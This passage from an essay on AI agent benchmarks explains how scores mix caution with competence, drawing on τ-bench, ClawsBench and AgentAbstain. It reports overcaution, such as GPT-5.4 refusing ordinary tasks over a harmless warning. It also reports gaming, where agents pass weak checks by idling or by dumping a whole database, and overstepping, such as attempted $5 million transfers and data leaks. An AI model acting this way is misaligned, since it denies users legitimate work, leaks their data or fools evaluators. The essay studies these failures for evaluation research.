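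These τ-bench tests favoured inaction because they wrongly counted an unchanged database as sufficient evidence that the agent had understood the rules. A harmful change to the database scored zero, the same as any other failure, so there was no large loss penalty to reduce. By contrast, CARLA correctly recorded how far each car drove and how many infractions it committed, but its formula gave repeated infractions so much weight that driving on lowered the score.

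The two problems therefore need different fixes. Recalculating the score from the same kind of records could correct CARLA's ranking, but a τ-bench evaluator needs more evidence, such as whether the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer why it could not be changed. Even under CARLA's old formula, a sufficiently good driver did best by finishing the route, whereas the idle agent passes τ-bench's impossible tasks however capable its competitors become.

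A weak check can also reward doing too much. In 2 per cent of the airline tasks and 3.6 per cent of the retail tasks, the evaluator only searched the agent's reply for a piece of text from the database. An agent could pass these tasks by printing the entire database, which a real company would regard as a serious leak of customer data.

### Failed tasks that look safe

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*, warn that an agent can falsely appear safe if it fails before it has a chance to cause harm. Their study, a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, examined whether agents leak sensitive information during routine office work when nobody is trying to trick them.

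In one of the 12 scenarios, an agent has to schedule a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of their last meeting. The notes from that meeting mention that the agent's company may sue the other. A capable agent sends the summary but keeps the legal discussion internal, while a careless one sends the notes to both companies. An agent that fails to send any email also leaks nothing, but this doesn't show that it can keep information confidential.

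Baek and colleagues gave each task separate criteria for correctness and safety, which a language model judged from the record of the agent's actions. If the agent never reached the step that a safety criterion concerned, the judge marked the criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the safety score. They point out that an agent that often fails early could still get a high score from the few criteria that remain, so they also report how many criteria went untested.

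These are the results for the Korean institute's six scenarios in its own testing environment, with 60 runs for each of three unnamed models. The last column shows what the safety score would have been if untested criteria had counted as safe:

| Model | Correctness criteria met | Safety criteria untested | Safety score | Safety score if untested counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2% | 4.6% | 83.8% | 84.6% |
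| B | 84.5% | 8.6% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| C | 74.2% | 19.1% | 80.2% | 84.0% |

Model C completed the least work and left the most safety criteria untested. It trailed Model A by 3.6 percentage points. Counting the untested criteria as safe would have cut that gap to 0.6 points, even though C had not handled any more data correctly.

The share of untested criteria also depends on the testing environment. On the Singapore institute's scenarios, Model A left 2.1 per cent of safety criteria untested in Singapore's environment and 12.8 per cent in Korea's. The same agent's safety score on the same tasks may therefore be based on fewer actual risks in one environment than in another.

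A model can score well on safety without avoiding the work. On the Singapore scenarios in Singapore's environment, Model B met all 290 safety criteria and 91.3 per cent of the correctness criteria. None of the safety criteria went untested, so the model faced every risk and avoided it. In other cases, agents completed the work but leaked data. In a scenario where agents turned internal security information into public reports, all three models met at least 97 per cent of the correctness criteria, but only 10 per cent of runs were fully safe.

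### Separate scores for success and harm

ClawsBench (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents on 44 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other services. The 24 safety tasks give the agent a chance to do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential files or deleting protected emails. On these tasks, an agent scores up to 1 for completing the work safely, 0 for doing nothing and as low as −1 for causing harm.

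Li and colleagues also report an unsafe action rate, which is the share of safety-task runs that score below zero, and a safe completion rate, which is the share that score at least 0.8. An agent that does nothing has a perfect unsafe action rate of zero, but its safe completion rate is also zero.

The need for both rates is clearest when agents lack instructions for using the services. In that condition, six models from early 2026 had unsafe action rates of only 0 to 4 per cent, but their safe completion rates were 0 to 2 per cent. Many of their runs ended within three steps. With instructions and a set of general rules, the same models did much more, both good and bad:

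| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe action rate | Safe completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

A single score combining these two rates would depend on the penalty. Suppose each safe completion scores 1, each unsafe run loses L points and every other run scores 0. With no penalty, Opus ranks first with 0.50. At L = 1, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 0.38, and at L = 3, GPT-5.4 leads with 0.20. Once L reaches 6, all six models average below zero, and an idle agent, which scores 0, ranks first. The differences among the top five models are too small to be statistically reliable.

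GPT-5.4's low unsafe action rate partly reflects unnecessary refusals. In 39 runs, it refused to continue after seeing a warning that authentication was disabled in the simulated service. The same model carried on normally after seeing the same warning in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. Its refusals on ordinary tasks lower its success rate, but refusals on safety tasks can prevent both harm and useful work. A low safe completion rate can be a sign of such refusals, but it can also come from lack of skill.

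Rabanser and colleagues, who left safety out of their overall reliability score, also publish separate accuracy, reliability and safety scores for 15 agents in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The three agents with accuracy below 30 per cent have the three lowest safety scores, from 0.77 to 0.92, while the five with accuracy above 70 per cent all score at least 0.97 for safety. The less accurate agents seem to have failed more often by doing the wrong thing than by doing nothing.

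One of the tracker's reliability measures could still favour an idle agent. Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it repeats a task, and its formula is

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, while one that fails every time scores a perfect 1. The least accurate agent on the tracker, which succeeds 16.7 per cent of the time, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, compared with 0.69 for an agent that succeeds 66.5 per cent of the time. An agent that did nothing would be perfectly consistent and would break no safety rules, so only the accuracy column would show that it was useless.

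## How to measure caution and competence separately

An average score combines how much risk an agent accepts with how well it judges that risk. Some methods for separating the two reuse the records of finished games, while others need either a new test under different penalties or agents that report their confidence. Each method has gaps, so using more than one is safer.

### Reporting the parts of the score

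The simplest method is to publish each agent's loss rate, how much it achieved, and how often it acted when it could have held back. For a Codenames team, these could be the share of games lost to the assassin, the number of turns taken in won games, and the number of guesses per turn. Each needs a confidence interval, because a small test leaves all three uncertain.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, gave 17 language models 263 pairs of tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. In one version of each task, the agent should do the work. The other version has a single change, such as a missing tool or a contradictory instruction, and the agent should refuse or ask a question. The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both versions correctly. Two models tied for first place:

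| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

The last column has a margin of error of about 5.5 points and does not show that the two models behave differently. Gemini completed more of the work it should have done, and Opus held back more often when it should have.

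A low loss rate can also be due to luck. In one of these tasks, the user asks for a transfer of $5 million from a personal bank account. Three models attempted the transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held less than $5,000. Evaluators should therefore include attempts as well as completed harm in loss rates. They should also report how many risky decisions each agent reached, as Baek and colleagues did with their untested safety criteria.

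These numbers still do not show whether an agent that loses often is bold or bad at recognizing danger.

### Recomputing the ranking under other penalties

A penalty sweep scores the same games under many penalties and records where the order changes. In single-team Codenames, agents A and B have the same average when the penalty is

L = [(1 − p_B)m_B − (1 − p_A)m_A] / (p_A − p_B)

where p is the loss rate and m the mean number of turns in won games. For Sonnet-3.5 and Llama-3.1, this gives the tie at about 19.1 turns. Repeating the calculation for every pair among five of the models that Stephenson and colleagues tested, each playing with itself, produces these rankings:

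| Loss penalty in turns | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 15 | o1-preview, Sonnet-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5, Llama-3.1 |
| 15 to 22 | o1-preview, then the other four in changing order |
| 22 to 60 | o1-preview, Llama-3.1, Gemini-1.5, GPT-4o, Sonnet-3.5 |
| Above 60 | Llama-3.1, o1-preview, Gemini-1.5, GPT-4o, Sonnet-3.5 |

As the penalty rises from 15 to 22 turns, the order of Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama reverses completely. The competition's penalty of 25 is just above that range. o1-preview loses less often and wins faster than Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini, so no penalty puts any of those three ahead of it.

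The crossing points come from only 100 games per team, so they need intervals too. An evaluator can calculate these by bootstrapping, which means thousands of times drawing games at random from the record, with repeats, and recalculating the crossing point.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-fficiency, a public leaderboard for agents that make software run faster. The leaderboard's scoring rule weights an agent's poorest results so heavily that the worst ten of the 498 tasks can carry between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the score weight. When Chen and colleagues limited the penalty for a poor result, six of the eight entries changed rank and 8 of the 28 pairwise comparisons reversed.

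A sweep assumes that agents would play the same way under every penalty. This assumption is reasonable for the Codenames models, whose prompts left out the penalty, but not for agents that adapt their play to a known penalty. A sweep also does not determine which penalty is appropriate.

### Do-nothing and always-safe baselines

Evaluators should also test an agent that does nothing and one that makes only moves it knows to be safe, and publish both scores alongside those of the other agents. If an agent scores below the do-nothing baseline, its actions lost more points than they gained.

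Some recent benchmarks check how an agent scores if it ignores the task. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, an agent that sends one fixed reply and stops completes none of the 397 tasks. AgentAbstain pairs each task where the agent should act with one where it should refuse, and an agent must get both right to score. An agent that always acts and one that always refuses therefore both score zero. An agent that ignores the task and acts with probability q gets both right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25 per cent. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could succeed in τ-bench by doing nothing. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty record still passes 5 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks.

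An always-safe baseline sets a higher standard. In two-player Hanabi, the rule-based agent IGGI plays only cards that are certain to succeed, and it averages 17.0 points when paired with a copy of itself. None of the 17 vision-language models that Xu and colleagues tested averaged more than 14.1, even when they kept their points from lost games. The models had the harder job of reading the cards from images, but a reader who saw only their scores would not know that a program that takes no risks can do better.

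The result depends on which safe program the evaluator chooses. Internal is equally cautious but averages only 11.0. A do-nothing baseline can also fail to reveal that a policy is partly passive. To expose the flaw in CARLA's old formula, for example, organisers would have needed a baseline car that stops partway.

### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory turns two rates into separate measures of competence and caution. H is the share of safe moves that the agent takes, and F is the share of dangerous moves that it takes. Then

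d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The first measure, d′, is the agent's discrimination, or how well it tells safe moves from dangerous ones. It is zero if the agent takes both kinds equally often. The second, c, is the agent's caution. It is zero if the agent refuses safe moves as often as it takes dangerous ones, positive if the agent leans towards refusing, and negative if it leans towards acting.

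Suppose a bold agent takes 90 per cent of safe moves and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. Since z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.20) = −0.84, its d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12 and its c is −½(1.28 − 0.84) = −0.22. A cautious agent takes 50 per cent of safe moves and 2 per cent of dangerous ones. Since z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.02) = −2.05, its d′ is 2.05 and its c is 1.03. The agents are almost equally good at recognizing danger, as measured by d′, but the cautious agent has a much higher c.

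The ranking of the bold and cautious agents on an ordinary test would depend on the penalty. If each faces 50 safe and 50 dangerous moves, the bold agent takes 45 safe moves and 10 dangerous ones, and the cautious agent takes 25 safe moves and 1 dangerous one. If each safe move taken earns 1 point and each dangerous one loses L points, the agents tie at L = 20/9, or about 2.2. Under any larger penalty the cautious agent ranks first, even though it is slightly worse at telling safe moves from dangerous ones.

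Liu and colleagues applied the same theory to their 17 models. They treated holding back as the response, so a positive c in their results means a leaning towards action. This table reverses the sign to match the definition used here:

| Model | Discrimination (d′) | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | −0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.73 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | −0.54 |

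GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are about equally good at telling when to act from when to hold back, but GPT-5.5 acts more readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o lean towards action by about the same amount, but Gemini is far better at telling the two situations apart. DeepSeek V4 Pro acted more often than V3.2, both when it should have and when it should not have. This was because it leaned further towards action (c fell from −0.49 to −0.76), while its ability to tell the situations apart was almost unchanged (d′ was 1.32, against 1.27 for V3.2).

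Paired tasks suit this method because each dangerous situation has a matching safe one. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs in industrial data analysis, where an agent should stop if, for example, its data come from an unreliable measuring instrument. On average, thirteen agents made the correct decision 92 per cent of the time when they should have continued and 19 per cent of the time when they should have stopped.

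The second rate depends on what counts as taking a dangerous move. Peng and colleagues counted any forbidden calculation, even if the agent left the result out of its report. Experts who reviewed reports from 11 of the agents estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47 per cent of the stopping points the agents reached.

### What signal detection assumes

The formulas assume that the evidence for safe moves and the evidence for dangerous moves follow normal curves of equal width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all of them. With equal widths, a graph of z(H) against z(F) at different levels of caution has a slope of 1, but the slopes Cacioli measured were mostly between 0.5 and 0.85.

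Unequal widths can make an agent's skill appear to change when only its caution has. Suppose the bold agent's slope is 0.6. If it became cautious enough to take only 2 per cent of dangerous moves, it would still take 71 per cent of safe ones, and its d′ would rise from 2.12 to 2.61. A small difference in d′ between a bold agent and a cautious one is therefore weak evidence about which is more skilled.

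The theory also assumes that an instruction to be more careful changes the criterion, c, but not d′. This is roughly true of language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to shift the models' bias reliably changed c in all 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move in either direction, and reliably changed d′ in only three. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on how often models refuse safe and unsafe requests.

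Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check each request for problems before acting. Opus 4.7 became more cautious, with c rising from −0.01 to 0.65, but its d′ barely changed, from 1.73 to 1.77. Gemini 3 Flash also became more cautious, but its d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90. The instruction listed the kinds of problem to look for, which may have helped Gemini recognize them.

An agent that never takes a dangerous move has no finite d′, because z(0) is infinite. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the number of moves taken and 1 to the number offered. With this correction, an agent that takes half the safe moves has a d′ of about 2.3 if it takes none of 50 dangerous moves, and about 3.1 if it takes none of 500. A longer test can justify more confidence in the agent, but part of the increase in d′ comes from the correction itself.

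Values of c from different benchmarks are not comparable, because each benchmark has its own mix of easy and hard cases. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test that has a common scale. The test asks models whether someone should use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule calculates how much the tool would help or harm, and the point on that scale where a model becomes more likely to say yes than no measures its caution. Of 21 models whose caution the test could measure well, 18 said yes less often than the rule justified.

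Some of this apparent caution came from a habit of answering "No". Dong and colleagues detected the habit by also asking reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, to which a cautious model should answer "Yes". In four of the 16 models they checked, this habit accounted for nearly all the apparent caution. Evaluators who use yes-or-no questions should therefore ask them in both directions.

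Ordinary Codenames records are also limited because each board has only one assassin and the records list the words the guesser picked but not the others it considered and rejected. An evaluator could instead ask the guesser, for each remaining word, whether it would pick that word for the current clue.

### Risk–coverage curves

If an agent reports its confidence in each decision, an evaluator can see how it would perform at different levels of caution by varying the confidence it needs before acting. Coverage is the share of decisions on which the agent acts, and risk is the share of those actions that go wrong. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) calculates both at each confidence threshold and plots the results as a risk–coverage curve. The threshold determines how cautious the agent is, and a lower curve means better judgement.

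Suppose two agents each make ten decisions and get two wrong. Agent A's mistakes are the two decisions it was least sure of, while Agent B's are the ones it was most and least sure of. With full coverage, both have a risk of 20 per cent. If each acts only on the five decisions it is surest of, Agent A makes no mistakes and Agent B gets one of the five wrong.

A curve can also show when extra caution gains very little. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands over decisions when its confidence falls below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it made 69 per cent of decisions itself, and 250 of those 251 decisions were valid. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced that share to 44 per cent but could have prevented at most one mistake, which was recoverable.

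Evaluators often summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better:

AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

Here c stands for coverage rather than the criterion, and r(c) is the risk at that coverage. This area gives great weight to confident mistakes. With ten decisions, a mistake on the most confident one affects the risk at every coverage and adds about 0.29 to the average, while a mistake on the least confident one adds only 0.01. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) proposes dividing the number of mistakes by all ten decisions, including those the agent declined. The two mistakes would then add 0.10 and 0.01.

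An agent can score well on either area and still perform poorly at the level of risk that matters. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) warns that a model trained to minimise the area may act on very few cases when the permitted risk is low. The evaluator should therefore also publish the coverage at the permitted risk. Risk–coverage curves cannot be drawn for agents that do not report confidence, and they are uninformative for agents that always report the same confidence.

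### Comparing agents at equal boldness

Even if agents don't report their confidence, an evaluator can compare two that take about the same amount of risk, and the one that loses less often is probably the better judge. For example, the GloVe codemaster played equally boldly with two different guessers, and o1-preview and Sonnet gave about equally bold clues.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares question-answering methods that answer exactly the same share of questions. It takes a model trained to abstain, measures the share it answers, and adjusts a confidence-based method to match. Any remaining difference in error rate must come from which questions each method answers.

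Moon used this approach to test whether models decline the right questions. For each model, Moon counted the questions it declined, then chose the same number to decline based on the model's own judgement of whether its answers were correct. The models' actual refusals lost about 7 more correct answers per 100 questions declined than this selection did. The selection's advantage disappeared when Moon based it on asking the model beforehand whether it knew the answer. The result therefore depends on which measure of confidence the evaluator compares refusals against.

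Equal boldness is hard to define outside question answering. Two codemasters with the same average clue number may face different boards or link words of different difficulty. Comparing agents at a single level of boldness is also not enough if their risk–coverage curves cross, because one agent may be better when both are cautious and the other when both are bold.

If an evaluator can calculate the odds of each move, as in Hanabi, they can compare the risk an agent accepts with its actual failure rate, without needing a matching agent. Real tasks rarely allow such a calculation, and it has to be exact. Fukushima and colleagues found that a shortcut that ignores what hints reveal about the other cards in a hand would have raised the gap for human pairs from 26.2 to 28.2 points.

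### Announcing different penalties

A test with announced penalties measures whether an agent can adjust its caution. The agent should act less often as the penalty rises, and it should never answer a question it declined under a smaller penalty. Moon recommends reporting how often the model abstains, how its decisions respond to the stated threshold, and which questions it answers. All three are needed because a model that always abstains passes both consistency checks.

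Evaluators should also check how their measure scores a gradual response. On Moon's 0-to-1 scale, a model that changes its behaviour gradually around the correct thresholds could score as low as 0.22, so a low score does not always mean the model ignored the rule.

The same test works for agents doing longer tasks, provided the evaluator measures behaviour on both safe and dangerous cases. When Peng and colleagues told their agents that stopping for a good reason would count as completing the task, the highest-scoring agent's correct stops rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but its correct decisions to continue fell from 82 to 67 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1's correct stops rose from 17 to 44 per cent, and its correct decisions to continue did not fall.

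The same instruction can improve one agent and make another overly cautious. Under the strict instruction that Liu and colleagues tested, the share of task pairs Gemini 3 Flash handled correctly rose from 40.1 to 62.9 per cent. Opus 4.7's share fell from 59.1 to 51.2 per cent because it now declined 41 per cent of the tasks it should have done.

This method measures how an agent responds to a stated rule, so it provides little evidence of how cautious the agent is when nobody mentions a penalty. Agents may also respond to the wording of the rule more than to the number in it, as most of Moon's models did.

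### Deriving the penalty from real costs

Organisers who want a ranking still need a scoring rule, even if they measure caution and competence separately. They can base the penalty on the purpose of the test, setting the ratio of penalty to reward equal to the harm of a catastrophe divided by the value of a success. If an agent saves a company $5 with each request it handles and a wrongly deleted account costs the company $500, the penalty should be 100 times the reward. The break-even risk is then 5/505, or about 1 per cent.

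Medical researchers do this with decision curve analysis, which evaluates tests that help doctors to decide whom to treat. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) gives the formula. With the symbols used here, it is

net benefit = Hπ − F(1 − π) · t/(1 − t)

where π is the share of moves that are safe and t is the confidence that an agent should have before acting. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the loss penalty, as in the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. If half the moves are safe, the bold agent from the earlier example has a net benefit of 0.35 at t = 50 per cent, and the cautious agent has 0.24. At t = 90 per cent, the figures are −0.45 and 0.16.

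People seldom know the costs exactly, so the calculation should cover a plausible range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* describes a medical decision in which only thresholds between 5 and 20 per cent are relevant, and recommends averaging over that range alone. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) adds that the area under a whole decision curve has no meaningful interpretation. Reporting results across the plausible range is therefore more useful than reporting one average over all penalties.

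There is no agreement on how heavily a score should penalize some harms, such as a death or a leak of private records. A very large penalty for a rare harm also makes the average score unreliable.

### Setting a maximum loss rate

Organisers can instead set a maximum loss rate and rank the agents that stay below it by what they achieve. They then don't have to express losses and achievements in the same units. Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat safety as a hard constraint, and Princeton's tracker includes a recommendation that agents meet minimum levels of safety and consistency before companies deploy them.

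With a limit of 15 per cent, three of the five Codenames models would qualify. Ranked by turns per win, o1-preview would come first, then Gemini, then Llama. With a limit of 10 per cent, only Llama would qualify.

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) shows how achievement can vary with the risk limit. Its system answers a question only if the estimated risk is within a set budget, and otherwise defers. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, it answered 33 per cent of questions with 98 per cent accuracy under the strictest budget, and 66 per cent with 95 per cent accuracy when the budget was doubled. On the harder GPQA questions, it answered none under any budget up to 35 per cent, so a risk limit, like a large penalty, can lead to complete inaction.

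A limit also lets a small difference in losses decide whether an agent passes. GPT-4o lost 16 of its 100 Codenames games and would fail a 15 per cent limit, while Gemini lost 14 and would pass. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 10 to 24 per cent and from 9 to 22 per cent, so chance could easily have reversed the result. An agent already below the limit gains nothing by becoming safer, and it may score best by taking more risks until its loss rate reaches the limit.

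Low limits take many games to verify. By the 3/n rule, an agent needs about 300 games without a loss to show that its loss rate is below 1 per cent. An agent with a true rate of 0.5 per cent meets the limit but has only a 22 per cent chance of playing 300 games without a loss. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.1 per cent has only a 74 per cent chance. Requiring such proof therefore favours agents much more cautious than the limit requires, unless the test is long enough to allow some losses.

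Testing alone is impractical for the strictest limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the target in American aviation of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion flight hours without such an error. The remaining assurance must come from evidence about how the system works or from safeguards that prevent the dangerous action.

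### Using head-to-head play

In a competitive game, organisers can avoid choosing a penalty by ranking agents on wins. Because the ranking depends on the opponents, organisers should publish the results for each pairing and include both fast and slow opponents. Telling similar agents apart also takes many games. If one agent wins 55 per cent of its games against another, it takes about 380 games for the 95 per cent confidence interval to exclude 50 per cent.

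Head-to-head play is appropriate only when a catastrophic move does no harm beyond losing the game, as in Codenames. Most practical tasks have no opponent, and even if organisers invented a race between office agents, an agent that deleted a customer's records would score no worse than one that finished second.

### Whether a leaderboard needs one number

Organisers who need a single ranking for a leaderboard can still publish one, as long as they also state the penalty they used and the range of penalties over which the order stays the same. For the five Codenames models, they could write, "This order holds if a loss counts as 22 to 60 turns." Readers who think a loss should count as 12 turns would then know to look for a different order.

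Some pairs of models can be ranked without choosing a penalty for losses. In three of the ten pairs among those five models, o1-preview both loses less often and wins faster than the other model. The ranking of the other seven pairs depends on how much a loss matters, and a single average doesn't show which pairs these are.

Even a score that seems neutral depends on a judgement about how much caution is appropriate. Suppose a benchmark counts the share of pairs in which an agent takes the safe move and refuses the dangerous one. If the two decisions are independent, the bold agent from the earlier example scores 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 per cent and the cautious agent scores 0.50 × 0.98 = 49 per cent. This benchmark treats refusing a safe move as being as serious as taking a dangerous one, which would be wrong if the dangerous move caused real harm.

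### When the cautious agent should win

Another objection is that a cautious agent should win if the catastrophe is real. This is correct if the penalty matches the harm and users must deploy each agent exactly as the evaluators tested it. A hospital or bank should not choose a reckless agent over a cautious one just because the reckless agent would perform better if it were equally careful.

But developers can sometimes change an agent's caution more easily than its judgement. If the bold agent in the signal detection example became as cautious as its rival and its discrimination stayed the same, it would take about 51 per cent of safe moves and 1.8 per cent of dangerous ones, compared with 50 and 2 per cent for its rival. The bold agent originally ranked lower, but it would be slightly better on both counts after this change.

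Developers need to test whether an agent can become more cautious before relying on it to do so. Under the strict instruction, Gemini 3 Flash held back correctly in 75 per cent of cases, up from 44 per cent, while its success on tasks it should have done fell only from 92 to 85 per cent. But many of the models that Moon tested barely adjusted to a stated threshold. If an agent cannot become more cautious, its high d′ is of little use to someone who needs a safe system now, and the agent that is already cautious is the better choice.
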